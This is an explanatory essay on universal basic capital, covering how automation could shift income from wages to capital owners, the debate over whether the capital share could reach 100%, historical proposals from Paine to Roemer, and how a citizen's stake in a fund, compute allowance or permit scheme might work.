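# Universal basic capital: giving every citizen a share of the returns from automation

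## Why automation may move income from workers to owners

Universal basic capital (UBC) is a proposal to give every citizen a lasting stake in productive assets, such as company shares, computing hardware or robots, and to pay them part of the returns. Most people live on wages, or on pensions and benefits partly funded by other people's wages. Supporters expect machines to do a growing share of the work, which would move income from workers to the machines' owners. Economists disagree about how far that shift could go. US figures show income moving towards owners, but this began well before current AI, so the figures don't resolve that disagreement.

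### Income, wealth and who owns what

Income is what a person receives over a period, and wealth is what they own at one moment, minus debts. Capital means productive assets, such as ovens, warehouses, patents, chips and robots. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. In the simple models below, the two shares add up to 100%.

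Capital income consists of a normal return and rent. The normal return is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. If savers can get 5% a year elsewhere, a machine that costs $100,000 has to bring in $5,000 a year after covering its own wear, or nobody will buy it. Anything the owner earns beyond that $5,000 is rent. Economists use the word for much more than payments to landlords. A company with no serious competitors earns rent, and so does the holder of a scarce site.

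The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on what full automation would do to inequality, Trammell and Patel (2025) give US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

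A falling labour share raises inequality because of the gap between those US numbers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that people differ in skill only within limits, since everyone has one brain. But a person can accumulate any amount of capital and leave it to their children. So when part of national income shifts from wages to profit, fewer people receive it, even if wages are no more unequal than before and the ownership of wealth hasn't changed.

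A made-up economy illustrates the rough size of this effect. Everyone earns the same wage, and the top tenth of the population owns 93% of the capital. The top tenth therefore receives 10% of all wages and 93% of all capital income. With a labour share of 60%, its share of national income is 0.10 × 60 + 0.93 × 40, or about 43%. The table repeats the calculation for lower labour shares and for a case in which the top tenth owns only 59% of the capital.

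| Labour share | Top tenth's share of income, owning 93% of capital | Everyone else's share | Top tenth's share of income, owning 59% of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 57% | 30% |
| 30% | 68% | 32% | 44% |
| 0% | 93% | 7% | 59% |

When labour's share of income falls by one percentage point, the share going to the top tenth rises by 0.83 of a point, because this group owns 93% of capital but earns 10% of wages. If it owned only 10% of capital, its share of income would stay at 10% even if labour's share fell to zero. This explains the interest in changing who owns capital.

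A smaller share of total income can still be more money if the economy grows enough. If the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, total income would have to grow to about 1.8 times its original size for the other nine-tenths to be as well off as before. If the labour share fell to zero, total income would have to grow to about eight times its original size.

The 93% is the richest tenth's share of US equity in 2024, which Berggruen and Gardels report in *Universal Basic Capital*. The richest tenth's share of all capital is lower, because many people outside that group own homes. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2026) put the top tenth's share of all wealth at 59%, the top thousandth's at 15% and the bottom half's at less than 3%. Which figure fits better depends on which assets gain from automation.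 Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house gains almost nothing, since it plays no part in making or running computers and robots, and that housing is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. About 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022. If Trammell and Patel are right about houses, the 93% column is closer to the truth for the income that automation adds. The example also leaves out taxes and wage inequality, and the latter matters because people with high wages tend to own more capital.

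### When human work stays scarce

None of this shows that automation lowers the labour share. For most of industrial history, adding machines made workers more valuable. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as hammers become more plentiful, the return on each one falls and the workers who use them earn more.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when their relative prices change. An input that becomes abundant ends up with a smaller share of income if the elasticity is below one (the inputs are complements on balance) and a larger share if it is above one (they are substitutes). Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They also note that, among countries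 at the technological frontier, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker.

AI might change the elasticity itself. Growiec and colleagues model an economy in which physical capital (including computing hardware and robots) needs instructions, and the instructions come from people or from AI software. If people and AI start with equal weight, then

AI's income ÷ people's income = (amount of AI ÷ amount of human work)^ω

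where ω is negative if AI and people are complements and positive if they are substitutes. Say AI becomes a hundred times as plentiful as human work. With ω at −1, people keep about 99% of the income paid for instructions. With ω at 0.5, they keep about 9%. The flood of AI is the same in both cases, and only the ease of replacing people differs.

Growiec and colleagues then follow three cases to their long-run ends.

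- AI as a tool. AI helps people do their work but can't replace them. AI software takes a growing share of income for a while. As it becomes abundant that share shrinks towards nothing, and the labour share settles at a stable positive level, because human work is still the scarce ingredient.
- Automation of some essential tasks. Workers move into the tasks that machines can't do. Output rises much further than it does with AI as a tool, but the automated tasks become cheap, so buyers spend more and more of their money on the tasks that still need people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The labour share ends up in the same place as with AI as a tool, though inequality may stay high for longer on the way there.
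- Automation of all essential tasks. This is transformative AI, meaning AI able to do almost all economically valuable work without people. Nothing now needs a human, and the labour share goes to zero. AI software doesn't keep the income either, since it can spread almost instantly to whatever hardware exists. The hardware is the bottleneck, and the share of income going to the owners of physical capital approaches 100%.

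So in this model, a single essential task that machines can't do would be enough to hold up the labour share eventually. But the results describe where the economy ends up without showing how long that takes, and a temporary fall in the labour share that lasted thirty years would cover most of a working life.

The recovery also depends on buyers shifting their spending towards human tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which each task always takes the same share of spending. The labour share in a sector therefore equals the fraction of tasks that people still do, and it does not recover after machines take over the rest. The paper calibrates the model to the European Union to study public budgets, which weaken when income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital. In its main scenario, machines take over another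 5% of tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, and wages rise even though labour's share falls.

Automation can raise wages when firms can add as much capital as they want at a fixed price. When Bastani and colleagues hold the capital stock fixed, wages fall because output no longer grows enough to make up for labour's smaller share of it. A falling labour share can therefore come with higher or lower pay, depending partly on how fast new machines arrive.

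### Could the capital share reach 100%?

Trammell and Patel's essay is about the case in which machines can do everything. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. When the rich accumulated capital faster, they pushed down the return on it and pushed up wages. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits.

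Full automation would remove that correction. Robots that need no workers stay useful as their numbers grow, so owners can keep accumulating them without lowering their own returns. Trammell and Patel estimate that if everyone owned the same mix of assets, the US income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. But company shares are likely to gain the most, and their ownership is far more concentrated than that of wealth overall. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, they think the income Gini could settle at about 0.95.

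Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to stay unequal, which would push inequality higher still. Small investors mostly can't buy into private companies during their fastest growth, as large investors can. The fraction of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive.

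The economist Brian Albrecht replied within two weeks, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI could make capital easier to substitute for labour and that the capital share could rise a long way, but he objects to the jump from "rising" to "100%". He sees only two ways the share could reach 100%. In one, machines are perfect substitutes for people, so humans have no comparative advantage at any task. In the other, people still earn something, but capital grows without limit until their earnings are a negligible share of income.

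Capital can grow without limit only if its return after depreciation stays above the reward savers want for waiting, however much capital already exists. Albrecht puts that reward at 3–5% a year, and savers stop adding capital once the return drops below it. Scarce land or energy could lower the return. So could technical progress, because a chip loses value when next year's chip is better, and investors need compensation for that loss as well as for physical wear. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might stop rising at 50%, 60% or even 70%. He reports that Séb Krier, in a separate piece, came to much the same view, that labour's share would fall to zero only under very specific conditions.

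The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions. Growiec and colleagues assume that the supply of AI keeps growing faster than human work, with enough new capital to match. In their model, the labour share then goes to zero even if AI is a good but imperfect substitute for people. Albrecht asks whether saving would make capital grow without limit, and doubts that their assumption could hold indefinitely on a planet with finite land and energy.

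His reply still leaves much of the worry about distribution unanswered. In the example economy, a capital share of 70% already gives the top tenth 68% of all income. His objection is stronger against the policy conclusion. He argues that as long as labour still matters to production, a tax on capital also hurts workers by leaving them with less capital to work with.

### What has happened to the US labour share

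US workers' share of income is at a record low on two measures. Employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The labour share in nonfarm business, a narrower part of the economy, was 52.7% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

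Pay has kept rising, but more slowly than output. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.4% over the year to that quarter, while hourly compensation after inflation grew by 0.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in the labour share. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports, from a November speech by Barr, that the share held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. He dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates it to the 1980s and refers to technological and structural causes that predate the AI boom. By either date, the decline was at least two decades old when ChatGPT appeared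 in late 2022.

AI may still have contributed to the decline in the last few years. In July 2026 Barr saw little evidence that AI was displacing jobs across the economy, though some evidence that it had made certain kinds of job harder for young people to enter. In November he still spoke of "relatively little displacement". But the labour share can fall without job losses if AI companies' profits grow faster than everyone's pay. There is more direct evidence for Europe, where a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues, cited by Growiec and colleagues, found that AI development lowers the labour share across regions. This supports the premise that AI can have this effect, but it doesn't show how much of the US decline is due to AI, and the older part of that decline needs another explanation.

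Some of the shift may come from how statisticians measure income. If a lawyer stops drawing a salary and becomes a partner, employee compensation falls even though the lawyer does the same work. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the money that goes to replacing worn-out equipment, so an economy that moves from long-lived buildings to chips that are obsolete in a few years will show a higher capital share even if its owners are no richer.

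Housing is another complication, because rent counts as capital income and can rise without any machine replacing a worker. Trammell and Patel report a finding by the economist Matthew Rognlie from the debate over Piketty's book. After he excluded housing and adjusted for depreciation and for changes in the relative price of capital goods, he found that the capital stock and the capital share in 20th-century Britain and France moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if capital and labour were complements.

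Market power can also lower the labour share, even when no tasks are automated. A company that faces less competition can charge more for the same product, and the extra income goes to its owners as rent. Barr thinks AI could either weaken or strengthen market power. Competition might turn AI into a cheap commodity that any small business can use, with the gains widely shared. But developers with more data and computing power have an advantage, and they can use their best models to build better ones, so a few firms may come to dominate, with the returns going mainly to their owners.

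## What counts as universal basic capital, and why people propose it

When profits go mainly to the owners of a few firms, a government could use universal basic capital (UBC) to make everyone an owner, instead of taxing the existing owners and handing out the money. Berggruen and Gardels, an investor and a magazine editor, made the case for UBC in an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). They call the approach predistribution because it changes who owns assets in the first place. The idea is much older than the name, which writers have applied to quite different schemes.

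### Four features

A scheme counts as UBC if it has these four features.

- It includes everyone. Nobody needs a job, spare savings or a low income to qualify.
- People's claim is on capital. What they receive rises and falls with the earnings of companies, machines or other productive assets, whereas a government sets the amount of an ordinary benefit.
- The claim lasts. It goes on paying for decades, ideally for life.
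- It yields a return that each person can spend.

A person could hold such a claim in an account of their own or as an equal part of a pooled fund. Growiec and colleagues allow for both, since they define UBC as a right to a share of capital income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use the term only where people own the assets themselves. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which here includes robots able to do physical work.) They sort proposals for sharing the gains by what the government would provide:

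- Universal basic income (UBI): cash for everyone.
- Universal basic services: free public services that cover all basic needs, including food and housing.
- UBC: capital assets of one's own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- Sovereign wealth funds, their term for public wealth funds: the state keeps the assets and distributes the dividends.

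Trammell and Ho think these proposals differ mainly in how much control people get over capital. With universal basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder, and the fund keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the votes and dividends to citizens directly. That wouldn't necessarily give citizens more control than a fund would, because a democratic fund that used its large holdings aggressively might have more influence than millions of small shareholders acting separately.

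Judged by the four features, a pooled fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend also counts as UBC. Its members get the same income from the same assets as they would from individual accounts, but they have no vote of their own and no asset in their own name. This difference matters a lot for some of the arguments below and hardly at all for others.

One-off grants are harder to classify. Le Grand, in *A Springboard for New Citizens*, uses "universal basic capital" to mean a single grant of money or a financial asset to every citizen, at birth or in early adulthood. He regards the grant and UBI as two forms of one policy because people can convert either into the other. They can invest the grant for an income, or borrow a lump sum and repay it from a basic income. At a return of 4%, the £10,000 he proposes would bring in £400 a year. But someone who spends the £10,000 at once has no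 capital afterwards, so a grant has all four features only if it has to stay invested.

Several existing schemes sit near the boundary.

- Alaska's dividend qualifies. The state pays residents a yearly dividend out of its oil wealth, although no resident holds an account or can sell their part.
- Norway's oil fund does not. It pays for public services, so no Norwegian has a personal claim on the return. Trammell and Ho put it closer to universal basic services, though Berggruen and Gardels list it among their models.
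- Child investment accounts, such as the US accounts that start with $1,000 from the government, qualify only in part. Children own real assets, but today's adults get nothing, and the holder can cash out from the age of 18. Berggruen and Gardels call such schemes embryonic.
- Pensions funded from wages, such as Australia's superannuation, fail on the first feature. They give people a lasting claim on capital, but only people who have had jobs, and the best paid accumulate the most. Berggruen and Gardels accept that large job losses would call for a fund with no link to employment.

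### Two centuries of proposals

Thomas Paine made the moral argument in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He held that the earth was the common property of the human race and that a farmer who improved a field owned only the improvement. Every landowner therefore owed the community a ground-rent. Since nobody can separate the soil from the work put into it, Paine proposed to collect the debt when owners died. He estimated England's capital at £1,300 million and assumed that a thirtieth of it, about £43 million, was inherited each year. A 10% tax on that, plus another 10% on whatever went to distant relatives or strangers, would raise about £5.7 million a year. Everyone, rich or poor, would receive cash payments from this fund as "a right, and not a charity", but would not receive a share in the land itself.

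Louis Kelso, a San Francisco lawyer, wanted people to own capital. In *Labor's Great Mistake*, Kelso (1950) argued that full employment was the wrong aim for a society in which machines could make so many goods. He thought people should take part in production as owners and enjoy the leisure that machines made possible. He and the philosopher Mortimer Adler later explained why ownership stays concentrated, in an essay now available from the Kelso Institute (2014). A company that pays for a new factory out of its profits makes its existing shareholders richer, so new capital goes to people who already own capital.

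Kelso's remedy was for households to borrow money to buy newly issued shares and repay the loan from the dividends. Suppose a household borrows $10,000 at 5% interest and buys shares that pay out 10% a year. The dividends clear the debt in about 14 years, after which the household keeps the full $1,000 a year. If the shares pay less than 5%, the dividends never clear the debt. *Implementing Universal Capital Accounts in the U.S* (Attenborough, 2022) extends the plan to everyone with an active Social Security number. Grants would cover part of the cost so that people would receive some income before the loans were paid off.

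In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade worried that automation could depress wages, make a few owners extremely rich and turn displaced workers into their servants. One of his remedies was to spread private property much more evenly, which he called a property-owning democracy. Another was for the state to own property and pay the income to everyone as an equal social dividend. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he imagined a state that owns about half of the nation's capital and lets private businesses manage it.

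The philosopher John Rawls adopted Meade's phrase "property-owning democracy". In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he objected that a welfare state lets a small class keep nearly all the means of production and then tops up the incomes of those who lose out. He argued that a property-owning democracy would spread capital and skills from the start, so that citizens could deal with one another as equals. He left the design of a scheme to others.

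The economist John Roemer designed a scheme of this kind in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every adult would receive the same number of coupons, which they could use only to buy shares through mutual funds. People could move their coupons between funds and would collect the dividends in cash, but they could not sell their shares for cash. When they died, their holdings would return to the state. Roemer expected that without these rules poorer people would sell to richer ones, and ownership would soon become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues, who name him as a forerunner of universal basic capital, want the same limit on selling for the same reason.

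In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed a large cash grant for young adults to use as they liked. Le Grand had been arguing for a smaller one in Britain since around 1990, and Thomas Piketty has since proposed €120,000 at age 25. Le Grand describes his grant as a springboard and UBI as a safety net. He cites British studies in which people who owned some assets at 23 had better jobs, earnings and health at 33 and 42, even after the researchers controlled for income, class and personality. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people with savings at 23 may be unusual in ways those controls miss.

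Le Grand was using the phrase "universal basic capital" by January 2019, in slides for LSE's *Springboard or Lifebelt* (2019), a debate on grants against basic income. In May, ScheerPost (2019) reported Berggruen using it for an alternative to UBI. Berggruen and Gardels meant a wealth fund in which every citizen has an investment account, and economists who write about AI now mostly use the phrase in roughly that sense. Gardels describes a variant in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, in which every American adult who votes in elections would have an account that tracks the stock market and stays locked for at least 20 years. This variant would lack the first of the four features, since people who don't vote would get nothing.

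| Proposal | What each person would get | Could they sell it or spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paine | £15 at 21, and £10 a year from 50 | Yes, it is cash |
| Kelso | Shares bought on credit | Yes, once dividends have repaid the loan |
| Meade | Private property, or a dividend from state-owned assets | The property, but not the right to the dividend |
| Rawls | Widely spread capital, with no set amount | He gave no rule |
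| Roemer | Coupons that buy only shares | Only for other shares, and they return to the state at death |
| Ackerman and Alstott | $80,000 at 21, with a high-school diploma and no criminal record | Yes |
| Le Grand | £10,000 on reaching adulthood | Yes |
| Berggruen and Gardels | An account in a pooled investment fund | It varies, usually after a long lock-in |

Similar ideas now have backers at both ends of US politics. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. So does Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026).

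### The argument that everyone helped to build AI

Many current supporters rely on an updated version of Paine's argument. It has four premises.

1. AI companies earn money partly from things they did not make, such as the written record, publicly funded research and users' data.
2. Whoever supplied or owns such an input has a right to part of the income from it.
3. These inputs belong to everyone equally.
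4. The payment should take the form of ownership.

The claim about inputs is the easiest to accept. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, says the models learned from books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research, and quotes OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, saying much the same. Lent, in *You Are Owed a Dividend*, adds that public money paid for the internet and that computing builds on decades of academic research.

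It is harder to show that whoever uses an input owes a share of the returns, because knowledge is unlike land. When a farmer fences a field, nobody else can use it, and Paine meant his payments as compensation for that loss. A company that trains a model on a book doesn't stop anyone else from reading it. Inherited knowledge remains open to everyone, including rival developers, even though Lent calls AI an enclosure of the commons. The loss is most plausibly in the wages of people whose work the model can now do.

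Paine's standard was that civilisation should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it began. By analogy, AI should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. That would justify compensating the people AI harms, but not obviously an equal share for everyone. Supporters of an equal share also need the principle that people who profit from a common resource owe something for it, even when they have taken nothing away. This doesn't follow from Paine's standard, but many people find it fair. Sanders states it outright, saying that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.

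The inputs also differ in who has a claim to them. Sanders says that AI companies have essentially stolen the work of millions of writers, artists and programmers. If so, the companies owe those people in proportion to what they took from each, and people who have published nothing have a much weaker claim. Inherited knowledge is a better argument for equal shares. Barnes's *Capitalism's Core Problem* (2021) starts from what it calls co-inherited wealth, which includes mathematics, law and the atmosphere. The people who developed mathematics and law are mostly dead, and nobody alive has a stronger claim to their work than anyone else.

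Even if everyone has an equal claim, the companies could settle it in cash. AI Pledge for Humanity, a public pledge with more than 1,000 signatories, bases its case for UBI on collective knowledge, public research and data. In *A Tax on Robots*, Varoufakis (2024), an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues for shares instead because users and taxpayers help to build up the companies' capital stock without pay. That makes them more like investors than suppliers, and investors get equity. He would have large technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay everyone a dividend. His argument is stronger for data that people are still producing than for centuries-old books.

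None of the premises settles how large the share should be. Paine set the community's part at a tenth, a rough figure that fits his remark that cultivation had multiplied the value of the land tenfold. There is no comparable figure for AI. A language model requires both the text it is trained on and the chips and engineers used to build it, so the whole product could be credited to either. Sanders asks for half of each company's stock but doesn't show how he arrived at that number.

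### Objections to the inheritance argument

The argument applies to far more than AI. A bakery, for example, relies on public roads, contract law and a few thousand years of knowledge about bread. Some supporters welcome this. In the World Economic Forum's *A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality* (2016), Varoufakis argues that people have always produced wealth collectively and that the propertied class then privatised it. Later in his pamphlet, Paine also says that nobody could accumulate personal property without society's help.

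This is hardly an objection to UBC in general, and it favours a stake in the whole economy over a large stake in a few AI companies. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat AI companies as a special case. They could reply that AI developers use other people's work far more directly than a baker does, and compete with the people who made it. But that reply again relies on the claims of particular writers and programmers.

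Another difficulty is that companies may already pay any debt to society through taxes, which governments spend on courts, schools and research. Someone who thinks companies pay too little can ask for higher taxes. Varoufakis replies that people will never regard a basic income as legitimate if it means "taxing Jill to pay Jack", so the money should come from returns on capital. Even if he is right about what voters will accept, that gives no reason to think companies owe society more than they pay in taxes.

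Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* notes that Sanders's plan is national, although its logic applies globally. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the public's half of the AI companies belonged equally to everyone in the world, Americans would be entitled to about 2% of those companies, but Sanders's fund would hold 50% on their behalf. Research funding is the only input that supports a national claim, because a particular country's taxpayers paid for it. Anyone who defends a US fund on grounds of inheritance has to rely on that funding or treat the fund as a first step towards something larger.

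Companies may already be repaying the public through cheap services. Someone who would pay $50 a month for an AI assistant but gets it for $20 gains $30 a month. Someone who uses a free version gains its full value to them. With more than a billion people using AI, the total could be large.

How far this answers the claim depends on competition, because the more of the gain that reaches users through low prices, the less rent is left for a public stake to share. Cheap services are still a poor match for an equal claim, since heavy users gain most and people who never use AI may gain little, even though their work helped train it. Access to a chatbot also can't pay for food, but that objection is about need, while the inheritance argument is about what people have a right to regardless of need.

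### Security and political standing

Other arguments for UBC would apply even if one inventor had built AI alone. The simplest is that a stake works as insurance. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define UBC as broad ownership of shares in AI companies and see it partly as protection against uncertainty about where AI is heading. If AI takes over translation, a translator loses wages, but shares in the companies that automate the work would offset some of her loss. However, if competition keeps AI companies' profits low, she could lose her job to AI while her shares pay almost nothing. Shares in a wide range of companies would protect her better, since the savings from cheap AI may become profit at other companies.

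Another argument for universal basic capital concerns political security rather than income. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that people would lose political leverage if machines did all the work. On this view, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because workers were valuable and could strike. Without that leverage, people would depend on the state's continued goodwill for a cash payment. Ownership might restore some of it. Trammell and Ho take this idea to its limit by imagining that each citizen owns particular machines and a switch that shuts them down, so that people could withdraw capital as strikers now withdraw labour.

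They also think the worry may be too fatalistic, since almost every developed country supports large groups whose labour isn't considered very valuable, especially the elderly. Pensioners are an imperfect precedent, because most worked and paid in for decades, but they show that transfers can continue long after people stop producing.

The argument from political standing concerns power over other people. Kelso compared owning capital to having the vote. He argued that private ownership of capital by all households would achieve economic democracy, as universal citizenship had achieved political democracy. Trammell and Ho argue that if a few people control the machines that produce most income, they may gain undue political influence, which harms everyone else. One household's ownership would therefore help to protect its neighbours too, which is a reason for the state to spread capital widely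 rather than leave each person to decide whether to buy any.

Some proponents argue that citizens need a say in what companies do as well as a dividend. Sanders would give the federal government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so that it could block decisions that hurt the public. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* warns that a private deal between Trump and Altman would probably produce non-voting stakes, which would give the public a financial return but no democratic say.

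Gardels, by contrast, presents UBC as individualist, with the state only collecting the shares and passing them on to personal accounts. That would give people property that no minister controls, but it would also spread the shareholder votes across hundreds of millions of small holders, few of whom are likely to use them. Sanders's fund would keep the votes together, under the control of whoever holds office.

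## How a citizen's stake would work

Most recent plans for public ownership of AI companies describe how the government would get the shares but include little detail about what happens next. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Scott Stanford complains that none of them explains how a person earns a stake, holds it or receives money from it.

Matt Bruenig's *Social Wealth Fund for America*, one of the older plans, describes a stake from start to finish. A government fund gradually acquires shares, bonds and property, and a Treasury-owned corporation manages them. Each citizen gets one share in the fund at 18 and can look up its value on a website like a stockbroker's. Every year the fund pays an equal dividend into each citizen's bank account. Citizens can't sell their share, and it goes back to the fund when they die. Other plans differ at almost every step, beginning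 with what the fund owns.

### What a stake could consist of

The simplest stake would be a broad share index, or a small part of every large listed company. Companies pay cash to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. *Citizen Capitalism* (Belinfanti, 2019) proposes a national fund financed by donations. It puts the usual dividend on US shares at 2–5% of their price and uses 2.25% in its calculations. It also reports about $1 trillion of buybacks in 2018 and values the whole US market at about $30 trillion, so buybacks came to roughly another 3%. At the 2.25% rate, counting only dividends would leave out more than half of the cash paid to shareholders.

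Sanders's bill, as the Hoover Institution describes it, would fill a fund with shares in AI companies, which are a narrower bet. They would pay off most if AI developers kept the gains from automation. In Growiec and colleagues' model of full automation, developers don't keep those gains for long, because income moves from AI software to the hardware that runs it. If that is right, a stake in companies that only develop models could do well for some years and then decline, while a stake in the owners of data centres and robots would keep its value. Nobody knows yet which companies will own that hardware, so there is good reason to own the whole market. An index would still miss unlisted companies.

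A compute allowance would give people computing power instead of shares. Altman suggested it in May 2024 as "universal basic compute". According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024), everyone would get part of GPT-7's computing power, a model that did not exist, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail, and Berggruen and Gardels say it is not yet clear how anyone would divide the compute in practice.

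Altman has since moved further from cash payments. In an interview on 30 April 2026, he said he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Nicolle Weeks quotes his alternative, collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

Few people could use much computing power themselves, so most would sell their allowance, probably through a broker, to companies that need it. Their income would depend heavily on how the state defined the allowance. If each person gets 1,000 hours a year on a standard chip, and an hour sells for $2, the allowance brings in $2,000 a year. If better chips then halve the price of the same computation every two years, it brings in only about $60 a year after a decade.

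The state could instead define the allowance as a percentage of all computing power, so that it grew with every new data centre. But if the state took a tenth of the data centres' capacity without paying for it, it would in effect be taxing sales of compute at 10% and collecting the tax in kind. The best argument for an allowance over cash is that its holders could still run an AI model even if the price rose beyond what they could afford.

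*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a plan for managing very advanced AI. As Growiec and colleagues describe the plan, countries would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build within the cap, and let companies trade the permits. The cap would make permits scarce, so companies would pay for them, and citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend.

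A bidder will pay up to the difference between what a robot will earn and what it costs to make for a permit to build it. If a robot costs $50,000 and will earn $250,000 over its life, in today's money, a permit can sell for as much as $200,000, about the price in the scenario. If the cap is so loose that companies can build all the robots they want, a permit is worth nothing. The income from permits therefore depends on the government keeping the number of robots below what companies would like to build.

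Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that in the scenario the dividend starts at $45,000 for every American adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. With about 270 million adults, the 2032 dividend would cost $12 trillion, more than a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. Such sums are possible only with the explosive growth the scenario assumes.

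Under this plan, citizens would own neither the machines nor the permits. Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a UBI, except that companies would find it harder to avoid because they would have to pay before the machine existed. The plan would be closer to UBC if the state gave each citizen permits to sell every year.

### Accounts, pools and eligibility

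Some plans combine individual accounts with a pooled fund. In Attenborough's plan, one trust does all the investing, and each person's account lists their shares in every company and any debt still owed on them. In Bruenig's plan, each person's single share is a claim on a pool, but it would look like an account on his website. He admits this is partly a "communications gimmick" to impress on people that they own the fund.

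Pooling usually saves money. Norway's oil fund spent 0.06% of its assets on management in 2017, according to Bruenig, while typical investment funds charged between 0.51% and 0.74%. On a $300,000 stake, that is $180 a year compared with at least $1,530. The cheapest index funds charged only 0.03%, so large individual accounts that used them would be just as cheap as a pool. Small accounts would cost more in proportion to their size, since a flat $10 a year for record-keeping takes 1% of a $1,000 account. Trammell and Ho add that a pool might also earn more if private companies are open only to large investors.

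Accounts let people choose their investments, so their stakes would grow unequal over time, while a pool would pay everyone the same. If two people each start with $10,000 in an account, and one earns 4% a year and the other 7%, they will have about $48,000 and $150,000 after 40 years.

A pool also makes births and deaths easy to handle. In Belinfanti's fund, a share reverts to the fund when its holder dies, which slightly raises the value of everyone else's, and each newcomer slightly lowers it. With separate accounts, the state has to find assets for each new member. The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year, so giving every baby a $300,000 stake would take about $1.1 trillion in assets annually. If accounts returned to the state at death, the country's 3.1 million annual deaths would supply about $0.9 trillion of that. If heirs kept them, the state would have to find the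 full amount every year, and some people would end up with several stakes.

Plans differ on who should be eligible. Bruenig would pay only adult citizens, with a separate allowance for children, and would ideally exclude retired people too. Belinfanti's fund is open to all adult citizens who register. She calculates that a $1 trillion fund would pay each member $100 a year if 225 million people registered and $225 if only 100 million did. Members would therefore gain when others didn't register, including people who struggle with forms or never hear about the fund. Automatic enrolment would better fit the idea of a universal stake.

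Belinfanti mentions that a fund could also admit legal residents who aren't citizens. Adding 10 million people to a pool of 340 million would reduce everyone's payment by about 3%.

### Selling a stake or borrowing against it

Like Roemer, Growiec and colleagues want to ban the sale of stakes so that the rich can't buy up everyone else's. Without a ban, that could easily happen, because rich and poor people value the same stake differently. If a stake pays $12,000 a year, an investor content with a 5% return would pay up to $240,000 for it. Someone with urgent bills, who would want a 15% return to make waiting worthwhile, would value it at $80,000. Both would accept a price in between, and after enough of these sales, most stakes would belong to people who were already rich.

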